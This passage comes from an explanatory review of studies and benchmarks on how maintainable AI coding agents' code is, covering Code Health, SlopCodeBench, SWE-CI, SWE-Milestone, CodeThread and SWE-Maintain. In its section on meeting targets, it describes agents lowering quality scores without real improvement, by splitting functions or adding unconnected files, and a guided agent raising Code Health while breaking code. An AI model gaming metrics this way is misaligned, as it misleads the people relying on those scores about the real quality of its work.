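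Code Health also does little to help predict whether refactoring a particular file will fail. Borg and colleagues built simple models to predict failures using Code Health, file length and how predictable the code was to the language model. Given one failed and one successful refactoring, these models would pick out the failure about 54–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Code Health contributed more than length did, but the files varied little in length. The study also measured the risk that a single rewrite would break contest code, not how hard it is to maintain a large system over many changes.

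### Meeting a target without a gain

Many teams set limits on these scores, for example by rejecting any function with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Suppose a price calculation has grown to 13 decisions, for a complexity of 14. An agent cuts it in two:

```python
def price(order):
    # ... first six decisions ...
    return finish_price(order, total, region, used_coupon)

def finish_price(order, total, region, used_coupon):
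    # ... remaining seven decisions ...
    return total
```

The two functions score 7 and 8, so both pass. Their total complexity is 15, one more than before, because each function's score starts at 1. The average per function has fallen from 14 to 7.5. But someone adding a delivery charge still has to understand all 13 decisions and now also follow values between the functions.

Splitting a function can be a real improvement. If one part handles discounts and the other handles tax, and each makes sense without the other, a developer can change the tax rules without reading the discount logic. The complexity scores would be 7 and 8 in that case too.

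Architecture scores have similar weaknesses. The four files in a cycle have a propagation cost of 100%. Adding four files that have no connection to anything lowers it to 20 of 64 pairs, or 31%, though the cycle is still there. An agent could also load a file by a name it assembles while the program runs, which hides the dependency from many analysis tools. Measures designed for agent-written code, such as structural erosion (the share of complexity in already complex functions) and verbosity (the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful), are also ratios, so adding simple code can lower them. An agent that keeps editing until a warning disappears can make changes like these without intending to cheat.

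### What happens when agents refactor

Agents do a lot of refactoring in real projects. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 14,998 agent commits, about 89% of them from OpenAI's Codex, in 1,613 Java repositories. In 3,907 of these commits, the message stated an intention to refactor and an analysis tool detected refactoring.

The median change in the number of code smells was zero. Changes such as moving part of a function into a new one had a clearer effect, shortening the affected class by a median of about 15 lines and reducing its complexity by about 2. These figures have the same problem as those for the split price function, because the study measured only the class that lost code. Creating a subclass removed a median of 87.5 lines from the original class, but much of that code presumably moved to the new one. The study also didn't check whether the software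 still behaved the same way.

Human refactoring doesn't reliably remove code smells either. Horikawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed smells and more than 30% introduced new ones. Agents and people made similar kinds of changes, with small edits inside a function accounting for 27.6% of agents' refactorings and 24.4% of people's. Their stated reasons differed more, as 1.1% of agents' refactoring commits aimed to reduce duplication, compared with 13.7% of people's.

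In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) tested whether a metric can steer an agent towards deeper changes. Borg, again an author, works for CodeScene. An agent running Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small open model, refactored 24,620 contest solutions once in each of two conditions. In the basic condition, it relied on its own judgement. In the guided condition, it could request a Code Health report, edit the file and request another report. The agent never saw the tests the researchers later used to check the code's behaviour.

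| Result, basic → guided | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 62.1% → 59.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 82.4% → 78.7% |
| Code Health rises | 30.6% → 69.6% | 46.9% → 81.8% | 43.0% → 77.2% |
| Both | 17.6% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% | 34.4% → 60.3% |
| Code Health rises but the code fails | 13.0% → 26.8% | 13.3% → 27.0% | 8.6% → 16.9% |

The last row is the difference between the two rows above it. With guidance, the agent produced working code with a better Code Health score far more often, but it also produced broken code with a better score about twice as often. A third of the guided Java changes that raised the score didn't compile or failed a test, and anyone looking only at Code Health would have counted them as improvements.

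The guided agent did make different kinds of changes. In Java, moving code into a new function rose from 6% to 45% of its refactoring operations, while renaming variables fell from 41% to 16%. A separate tool that doesn't use Code Health detected this shift. Large and complex functions became much less common, but the new functions needed many values passed between them. The number of Java functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825, compared with about 2,800 in the basic condition. The agent had often replaced one kind of difficulty with another, which Code Health scored as an improvement.

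Guidance also worked worst on the code that most needed improvement. Below a Code Health score of about 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python, the guided agent was less likely than the basic one to produce a working improvement, mainly because it broke more code. These thresholds are rough because few files scored that low, and they apply only to this model and setup. The guided agent used three to five times as many tokens. Some of the benefit may have come from getting any outside feedback at all, an effect the experiment didn't separate from that of the reports' content.

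An agent that compiled its code and ran tests would avoid many of these failures, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes. But a cautious agent can also restructure less. In the earlier experiment by Borg and colleagues, Claude Code could not run code either, and it broke only about 5% of files. About 65% of its successful refactorings left Code Health unchanged, because it mostly renamed variables and tidied formatting. When prompted directly, the same model broke about 15% of files but produced a working version with better Code Health more than twice as often.

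Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge that, because Code Health both guided the agent and measured its success, their results show that an agent can raise the score, but not necessarily that the code is easier to maintain. Testing that would mean having developers or agents add the same new features to both the original and the refactored files, then comparing how long the work takes and how much of it fails.

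## What happens when an agent keeps extending its own code?

When an agent extends its own program several times, the code usually becomes more repetitive, and more of its logic collects in a few complex functions. The agent also passes fewer tests on later tasks, probably in part because those tasks are harder. The decline in code structure is a weak predictor of which later tasks the agent will fail.

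### Building a program in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents have to build on their own earlier design decisions. Its May 2026 revision has 36 problems, which the researchers wrote by hand and divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. For each problem, the agent starts with an empty directory and writes a program for the first checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and has to extend its existing code. It has no memory of earlier sessions, so it can only find out what it did before by reading that code.

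In one problem, `code_search`, the agent builds a command-line tool for searching source code, in five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or regular expressions.
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code, with placeholders that can match any expression.
4. Add rules that select particular kinds of code, and automatic fixes for what they match.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

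An agent can pass the first checkpoint with code that assumes Python throughout, but it then has to find and change those assumptions at the second checkpoint, and perhaps again at the fifth. If the agent keeps all language-specific code together, it only has to add to that code. The specifications describe the tool's commands, input and output but not its internal structure, so the agent has to make this choice itself.

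The agent never sees the tests or their results, only a few examples in the specification. Core tests check the features that the specification states or shows, error tests check how the program handles failures, and functionality tests check the new behaviour more thoroughly. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. There are three ways to pass a checkpoint:

- **Strict:** every test passes.
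- **Isolated:** every test passes except possibly the regression tests.
- **Core:** the core tests pass, whatever happens to the others.

### Pass rates

The researchers tested 15 models, mostly in their developers' own agent software, such as Claude Code or Codex. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 had the best strict rate, 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. These are some of the results, with two quality scores, erosion and verbosity, for which lower is better:

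| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Opus 4.6 had the best core rate, although the paper's text names Opus 4.5. Across all models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold.

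The strict rate is very harsh because one small mistake can make an agent fail all five checkpoints. Suppose an agent's search tool mishandles one unusual file at the first checkpoint. Nobody tells the agent, and the same test runs again as a regression test at every later checkpoint. Agents also have to infer some edge cases that the specifications don't spell out. The researchers checked that the problems were solvable in principle, but they give no pass rate for human developers, so it is hard to know how bad 14.8% is.

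The core rate leaves out old mistakes that only regression tests would catch, so its fall is more informative. But the third checkpoint requires matching the structure of code, which is harder than searching for text, so an agent that wrote perfect code at the first two checkpoints might still fail the third.

Newer models have improved only a little on the strict rate. Snorkel AI, a company that helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard on its page *Software Engineering*. GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate, at 16.33%, or 32 checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 are next among the newer models, both at 14.29%. An earlier version of the leaderboard also listed GPT 5.5 at 14.29%, one checkpoint fewer than in the paper. Core rates have risen more, to 73.98% for Opus 5.5.

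### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues wanted to measure how agents squeeze new features into existing functions instead of giving them functions of their own. They first calculate a mass for each function:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

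Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_matches` | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| `read_rules` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `print_match` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only `find_matches` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 120 / 160 = 0.75. If an agent adds a feature to that function, raising its complexity to 16 and its length to 144 lines, its mass becomes 16 × 12 = 192 and erosion rises to 192 / 232 = 0.83. If the agent instead puts the 44 new lines in a separate function with a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 0.62.

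The cutoff can exaggerate small changes. If `find_matches` had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0. One more decision in the function would raise erosion to 110 / 150 = 0.73.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

verbosity = lines that match a pattern, are duplicates or both ÷ all lines

A program's verbosity is the fraction of its lines that are duplicated or match certain patterns, such as a variable that is used only once or a loop that rebuilds a list unnecessarily. If a 200-line program has 40 lines that match a pattern and 30 duplicated lines, and 10 of those lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 60 / 200 = 0.3.

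Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the added verbosity came from copying. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

In one run, Opus 4.7 wrote a `main` function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Its complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass increased about 18-fold. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options. The last version read seven options by hand, with separate blocks of code for `--role admin` and `--role=admin`, and the same pair for each of the other six. Adding an eighth option would require writing another pair or cleaning up the first seven.

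OpenAI's models had been improving by this measure, with erosion falling from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5. Erosion for Anthropic's models rose from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. If Snorkel AI still calculates erosion in the same way, the newest models are no better than GPT 5.5. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.559 at its highest effort setting and 0.701 at medium, so the effort setting can matter as much as the model. The leaderboard's verbosity scores seem to be on a different scale from the paper's.

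### Does erosion make the next task harder?

The study's best evidence on this question is in an appendix, where Orlanski and colleagues tested whether properties of the code predicted the result at the next checkpoint. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Property of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
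| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the agent will pass the next checkpoint, and changing the cutoff or the weight given to length didn't improve the prediction much. Line count predicts both failure and cost better, much as file size did in Sjøberg and colleagues' experiment with professional developers. So later checkpoints may cost more mostly because the programs have grown, and some growth is unavoidable when a program gains features.

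These correlations don't rule out harm from poor structure. The damage may take more than one checkpoint to appear, or may affect only features that touch the worst functions. A correlation across 36 very different problems could easily miss either effect. But given these correlations, a rise in erosion alone isn't evidence that later work will fail.

### Agents' programs and human repositories

To find out if this decline is normal, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history, 13,667 in total.

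| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share where verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share where erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The gap in averages is large, and only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. One was Hugging Face's transformers library, which has a separate implementation for each family of models, so a high score can also result from how developers choose to organise their code.

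The difference in speed is much less convincing, because the steps aren't comparable. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small program, while a human step is the gap between two sampled commits, often in a program so large that a badly written feature would hardly change the average. Verbosity also rose in most human repositories, nearly as often as in the agents' programs.

The human developers also wrote different programs from the agents. A small command-line tool may have one large function that reads its options, while a library may have hundreds of short ones. The patterns used to identify wasteful code are also biased, because the researchers based them partly on verbose code they had observed and on complaints from social media. Patterns chosen this way will detect the faults people associate with agents more easily than the faults people make themselves. It would be fairer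 to compare the agents with developers who solved the same 36 problems under the same conditions.

Starting from nothing also makes the benchmark unlike work on a large codebase. The decline could be slower in an established project, where an agent can copy conventions and reuse functions, or faster, because there is far more code to overlook.

### Asking for better code

The agents in the main experiment were told only to solve the specification and keep a list of the packages they needed. Orlanski and colleagues also tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which warned against huge functions, long chains of conditions, unnecessary checks and similar habits. The table compares it with the ordinary prompt on three OpenAI models:

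| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The prompt greatly improved both quality scores, and GPT 5.5's average erosion fell below the human average. A second prompt, which told agents to plan first and refactor at the end, had a smaller effect. But both prompts mostly improved the quality of the code at the start. The code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and the researchers conclude that prompting doesn't stop the decline.

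That conclusion is a little too strong for three models, because GPT 5.4's code improved between the first and last checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt. The scores may also overstate the prompt's benefit, because the prompt names several of the habits that the metrics count. Both prompts raised costs by about 12% on average, and most strict rates fell. GPT 5.5 passed 11 fewer checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, so code that was cleaner by these measures did not lead to more correct programs.

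### Tasks from real project histories

Three other benchmarks use existing projects, which makes the code more realistic. They differ in what the agent has to build on:

| Benchmark | Starting code | What carries forward | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | Empty directory | The agent's files | Every checkpoint |
| SWE-CI | A developers' commit | The agent's files, for up to 20 rounds | Every round |
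| SWE-EVO | A developers' release, for every task | Nothing | The final code |
| SWE-Milestone | A developers' release | The agent's files and its memory of the session | Every milestone |

SWE-CI, by Chen and colleagues, has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task uses two versions of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Two agents start from the older version and try to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent then changes the code to meet them.

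After each round, the benchmark calculates how far the code has come. Let n be the number of tests it passes, n₀ the number the older version passes and n₁ the number the newer version passes:

a = (n − n₀) / (n₁ − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is below n₀

EvoScore is a weighted average of a over N rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

With γ = 1, every round counts equally, and a higher γ gives later rounds more weight. Suppose the older version passes 100 tests and the newer one 140, and an agent's code passes 120, 130 and then 110 over three rounds. The values of a are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, so the EvoScore is 0.5 when γ = 1 and 0.43 when γ = 2. If the first and last results were swapped, the score with γ = 2 would be 0.54.

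EvoScore gives later rounds more weight as γ increases, which should reward maintainable code because shortcuts are expected to hurt in those rounds. Chen and colleagues found that Kimi, GLM and Qwen models moved up the ranking as γ increased, while GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models moved down, and took this as a difference in emphasis on maintainability. But a model that starts slowly and catches up would also move up, however messy its code, so a rise in the ranking doesn't by itself show that a model's code is more maintainable.

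Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions in over half of the tasks. But the agents weren't allowed to run tests, and most developers would break things more often under that rule. Regressions became more frequent over time for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. That would produce more regressions in later rounds even if the code had not become harder to change.

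*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses larger tasks instead of linking tasks together. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent gets one release of a Python project and the notes for the next release, and must make all the changes at once. The projects average 78,000 lines, and the developers edited an average of 611 lines in 21 files to make the changes in each task.

GPT-5.2 resolved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but at most 22.9% of SWE-EVO. The SWE-EVO paper gives 25%, by GPT-5.4, as the best result, but its table shows GLM-4.7 resolving 39.6% with the SWE-agent software. The same model resolved only 4.2% with OpenHands, so the choice of agent software can greatly affect the result. The tasks that no combination of model and software resolved were linked to an average of 14.8 pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group.

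Every task in SWE-EVO starts from code that human developers wrote, although the benchmark is sometimes grouped with benchmarks of long-term maintenance. It therefore shows how far scores can fall when tasks get bigger, even when no agent starts from agent-written code.

### Harder tasks or worse inherited code?

A fall in an agent's score between its first task and a later one has two parts:

fall = (score on first task, clean code − score on later task, clean code) + (score on later task, clean code − score on later task, agent's code)

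An agent's score can fall over a series of tasks because the later tasks are harder or because the agent has to build on its own earlier code. For example, an agent might score 60% on the first task and 30% on the fifth. If it would have scored 35% on the fifth task from clean code, then 25 of the 30 lost points come from the harder task. If it would have scored 60%, all 30 come from its own earlier work. SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI measure only the total drop, so the falling scores they report could come from either cause.

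*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also known as EvoClaw, measured the second part more directly. It divides the recent histories of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related commits. The projects span five programming languages and range from 48,000 to 476,000 lines. The developers changed an average of 570 lines across 27 files per milestone. In the continuous condition, an agent works through a project's milestones in one long session and builds on its own code. In the independent condition, it starts each milestone from the developers' code.

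The score for a milestone combines two measures:

recall = fail-to-pass tests fixed ÷ fail-to-pass tests required

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent fixes 15 of 20 required tests and breaks 4 others, its recall is 0.75, its precision is 16 / 20 = 0.8 and its score is 77%. An average milestone has 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that must keep passing, so an agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 1% of the others (62 tests) scores 37%.

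In the independent condition, scores were over 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the continuous condition, at 38%. The gap was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously. The milestones are the same in both conditions, so harder tasks can't explain the difference.

The comparison still somewhat favours the independent condition. While preparing the benchmark, the researchers had a strong agent attempt each milestone independently and added missing details to the specification where it failed, until the best models typically scored 80–90%. The high independent scores are partly a result of this process, although the researchers also ran whole sequences to look for gaps. The long session may also hurt the agent's performance, because the software has to summarise the agent's earlier work when the context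 fills up.

A more basic problem is that the code an agent inherits from earlier milestones can be wrong, badly structured or both. If the agent leaves a feature half finished at the second milestone, the fifth may fail because it needs that feature, even if the code is well organised. One early mistake can make dozens of later tests fail or stop them from running at all. Such failures are serious, but tests can detect them, unlike degradation that goes unnoticed because the tests still pass.

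Errors seem to explain much of the gap. As sessions went on, the stronger models kept implementing new features at a fairly steady rate, while precision levelled off because broken tests piled up. For much of the first half of a session, agents needed fewer turns per milestone than when they started from the developers' code, probably because they already knew the project. Effort rose later, when there were more errors to debug. If poor structure had been the main problem, new features should have become harder to add as well.

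The agents did cause some structural damage. Nushell is a command-line shell whose type checker reports an error when a command produces the wrong kind of data. One agent changed that error to store the expected type as plain text, whereas the developers had kept it as structured data that other code could examine. The agent's version passed all the new tests, but any later feature that needs the type has to extract it from the text or undo the change. This is one of three examples that Deng and colleagues give, and the examples don't show how common such damage is or how much it lowered later scores.

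## Is agent-written code harder to build on than human-written code?

In two experiments from 2026, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code, by about 5 percentage points. Much of the difference seems to come from bugs in the inherited code, and there is little evidence so far that agent-written code that works correctly is harder to change. But neither experiment followed more than three changes in a row, and the only controlled experiment with human developers took place before coding agents were common.

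### The paired design

In SWE-Milestone, agents did much worse when building on code they had written themselves. This could be because the code was unfinished, wrong or badly structured, or because the agents were working in one very long session. In a cleaner, paired comparison, researchers give the same agent the same later task twice, changing only who wrote the starting code, and score both attempts with the same tests.

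If both attempts pass or both fail, the pair doesn't affect the result. Only discordant pairs do, where one attempt passes and the other fails:

difference = (pairs that pass only from agent-written code − pairs that pass only from human-written code) ÷ all pairs

In one comparison of 1,996 pairs, described below, agents succeeded only when starting from human-written code in 346 pairs and only when starting from agent-written code in 66. Their success rate was therefore 14.0 percentage points lower when starting from agent-written code ((66 − 346) / 1,996).

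Agents don't produce the same patch every time, so some pairs would be discordant even if both attempts started from identical code. These chance differences should roughly cancel out over many pairs, but they can easily decide the result when there are only 16.

### CodeThread: rewriting existing functions

In June 2026, Patel and colleagues published CodeThread, a method for turning ordinary benchmark tasks into paired comparisons. It works as follows.

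1. The researchers take a benchmark task, which comes with an issue, the starting code and tests. They delete the bodies of functions involved in the task, leaving only each function's name and parameters.
2. A language model reads the original functions and writes a detailed description of them. An agent writes new bodies from that description.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version if it passes every pass-to-pass test and still fails every fail-to-pass test. It has then restored the tested behaviour without fixing the issue early.
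4. An agent running the same model attempts the original issue twice, once from the developers' code and once from the agent's version. The benchmark's own tests score both attempts.

The method suited 1,377 tasks from 78 repositories in 10 languages, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and FeatBench, a benchmark of new features. This table shows how many points each model's resolve rate changed by when it started from agent-written code. It covers only the 406 tasks that reached the last step for all four models.

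| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Resolve rates fell in 12 of the 16 combinations, but some of the changes mean very little because they involve only one or two tasks. The FeatBench row covers 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points is one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points is two. The percentages for SWE-bench Multilingual are consistent with a set of 32 tasks, which would make every change in that row a single task. GLM's drop of 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro is stronger evidence because it amounts to about 34 tasks.

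A conference abstract, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), seems to describe an earlier version of the experiment. It reports consistent drops of 1.0 to 13.0 points, but in the fuller results three combinations improved and one stayed the same.

The full results also include tasks that reached the last step for only some of the models. Across all four models, the pass rate was about 5 points lower when starting from agent-written code, with the drop ranging from about 1 point for GPT-5 to 9 for GLM. In 454 pairs, only one of the two attempts passed, and in 292 of those it was the one that started from human-written code. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split. The evidence is a little weaker than the split suggests, because one task can supply up to four pairs, one for each model, and those pairs are not independent.

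Task selection could bias the result in either direction. Patel and colleagues say their filter keeps a large majority of tasks, but the full results cover only 704 of the 1,377 for GLM and 754 for MiniMax. Step 3 discards agent versions that broke tested behaviour, which makes agent code look better. It also discards versions that already passed a test for the later issue, which could make agent code look worse, since some of them may have been better starting points than the original.

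Models may also have memorized these public repositories during training. A memorized fix fits the developers' code better than it fits a rewritten function, so part of the gap could come from memorization rather than from code quality.

### What predicted failure in CodeThread

Patel and colleagues then looked for properties that distinguish the two kinds of discordant pair. They had complete data for 405 of them and fitted a logistic regression:

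log(odds that only the attempt from human-written code passes) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Each x is a property, such as how much more complex the agent's version is than the developers' original. The model also adjusts for the benchmark and the language model. Each property's odds ratio is e to the power of its coefficient b. A ratio of 1 means the property makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 favours the human-written start.

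| Property | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cyclomatic complexity in inherited code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Extra cognitive complexity in inherited code | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Extra Halstead volume in inherited code | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Extra lines in inherited code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Changed input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
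| Extra lines after the later task | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Easier task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

None of the four static metrics of the inherited code predicted which attempt would fail, much as erosion barely predicted later failures in SlopCodeBench, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect. Changed validation or error handling was a clearer signal, with an odds ratio of 1.83. If the human-written start would otherwise do better in 60 of 100 pairs where only one attempt failed, that ratio raises the number to about 73. The extra lines of code after the later task are harder to interpret, because a struggling agent may write more code.

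In one Go project, the original function stored the time of the latest heartbeat, a signal that a program is still running. The agent's version returned without storing the time. The existing tests passed, but the later task failed because it needed that time and the date was empty. In a TypeScript project, the agent added a "disabled" property to a menu option, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. The agent later gave a new option the same property, and all nine tests failed.

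A language model labeled which versions had changed validation or error handling. A human reviewer who could see the model's reasoning agreed with 48 of the 50 labels they checked. Labels from a second model gave a similar odds ratio, 1.70.

Some of these changes may not be the agents' fault. The paper gives an example of the descriptions used in step 2, for a function in the astronomy library astropy. The description requires an error if two inputs have incompatible shapes, but its step-by-step instructions don't include that check. If the original function didn't include it either, an agent that added the check to follow the description would be counted as having changed the validation.

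The regression explains little of the overall pattern, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model examined 262 of the failures from agent-written code and, in 54 of them, linked the failing test to a difference in the inherited code. Without those 54, 238 pairs would still favour the human-written start and 162 the agent-written one, so more than half of the gap has no known cause.

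In most cases where researchers know the cause, the agent's code behaved incorrectly or changed existing behaviour. A test that checked the stored heartbeat would have failed as soon as the agent rewrote the function. These cases show how agent code can pass its tests and still damage later work, but they don't show that correct agent code is harder to change.

### SWE-Maintain: three changes in a row

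Pan and colleagues designed SWE-Maintain (October 2026) to separate two reasons why agent-written code might hinder later work. The starting code may already fail tests from earlier tasks (inherited test failures), or it may work but be harder to build on (code debt).

SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode has three tasks, which are real changes to the repository in their original order. The researchers applied the developers' patches one after another and checked that every test from earlier tasks kept passing, except where the developers had later changed that behaviour on purpose. If one of those tests fails after an agent's change, the agent must have caused the failure. The agents never see the tests.

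An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from code containing its own earlier changes, with a new session each time. The study ran each of five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with each of two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

Both attempts at the first task start from identical code, so any difference between their scores should come from chance. The attempts from the agent's own history scored 1.8 points higher on that task, so chance is unlikely to explain a loss on the later tasks.

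This table shows the change when agents start from their own code, in points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Condition of the agent's own code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
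| Passes them, and the new task isn't already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when building on their own code than on human-written code. About 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost came from pairs where the agent's code already failed earlier tests. When the agent's code passed those tests, the study found no measurable disadvantage.

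The last column somewhat overstates the damage. If the starting code fails an earlier test, an attempt can count as a success in that column only if the agent fixes the fault without being told about it or seeing the tests. Agents ended with every test passing in only 1.9% of the pairs that started this way. The loss on the new task alone is a fairer measure.

In 28% of inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the feature was missing. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some of that code may have worked but used different names from the developers'. When Pan and colleagues counted only the cases with wrong results, agents' success rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower when they started from their own code, so naming differences can't explain the whole drop.

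### An agent that reused its own mistake

python_unidiff is a library for reading diffs, the files that list which lines a change adds and removes. In one SWE-Maintain episode, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to add a function that reads a diff from a string. In simplified form, the two solutions were:

```python
# Developers
def from_string(cls, data, encoding=None):
    return cls(StringIO(data))

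# Agent
def from_string(cls, diff, encoding=None):
    return cls(diff.splitlines())
```

`StringIO` lets the program read a string as if it were an open file, with the line endings intact. The agent used `splitlines()`, which removes the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let the main constructor accept strings too. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used `StringIO` and passed. When it started from its own code, it read its earlier function, used `splitlines()` again and failed.

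The agent could solve the second task, since it did so when it started from the developers' code. This single case supports the idea that agents copy poor solutions from the repository they are working in. A person might well have done the same, because reusing a project's existing approach is usually sensible. Pan and colleagues count the case as an inherited test failure, but in a project without that test, the fault would have spread to a second function unnoticed.

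### Do the two experiments contradict each other?

CodeThread found a loss even though every agent-written start had passed the existing tests. SWE-Maintain found no clear loss under what sounds like the same condition. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 78, including the large projects in SWE-bench Verified | 50, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python |
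| Agent's earlier work | Rewrites existing functions from a detailed description | Makes one or two changes from short instructions |
| Tests the earlier work has to pass | The benchmark's tests of existing behaviour | Hidden tests written for each earlier task |
| Later task | Developers' fix changes an average of 3.3 files | Developers' fix changes a median of 1 file and 17 lines |
| Attempts from each start | One | One |
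| Loss when the starting code passes | About 5 points | 1.1 points (from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6) |

The most important difference is probably the tests. SWE-Maintain's tests check the behaviour the agent has just added, while CodeThread's cover existing features and may barely check how a rewritten function handles bad input. The function that never stored its heartbeat passed in CodeThread, but a suitable test in SWE-Maintain would have caught it, and it would have counted as an inherited failure. The two studies may therefore classify the same kind of fault differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers linked only 54 of CodeThread's failures to a difference in the inherited code.

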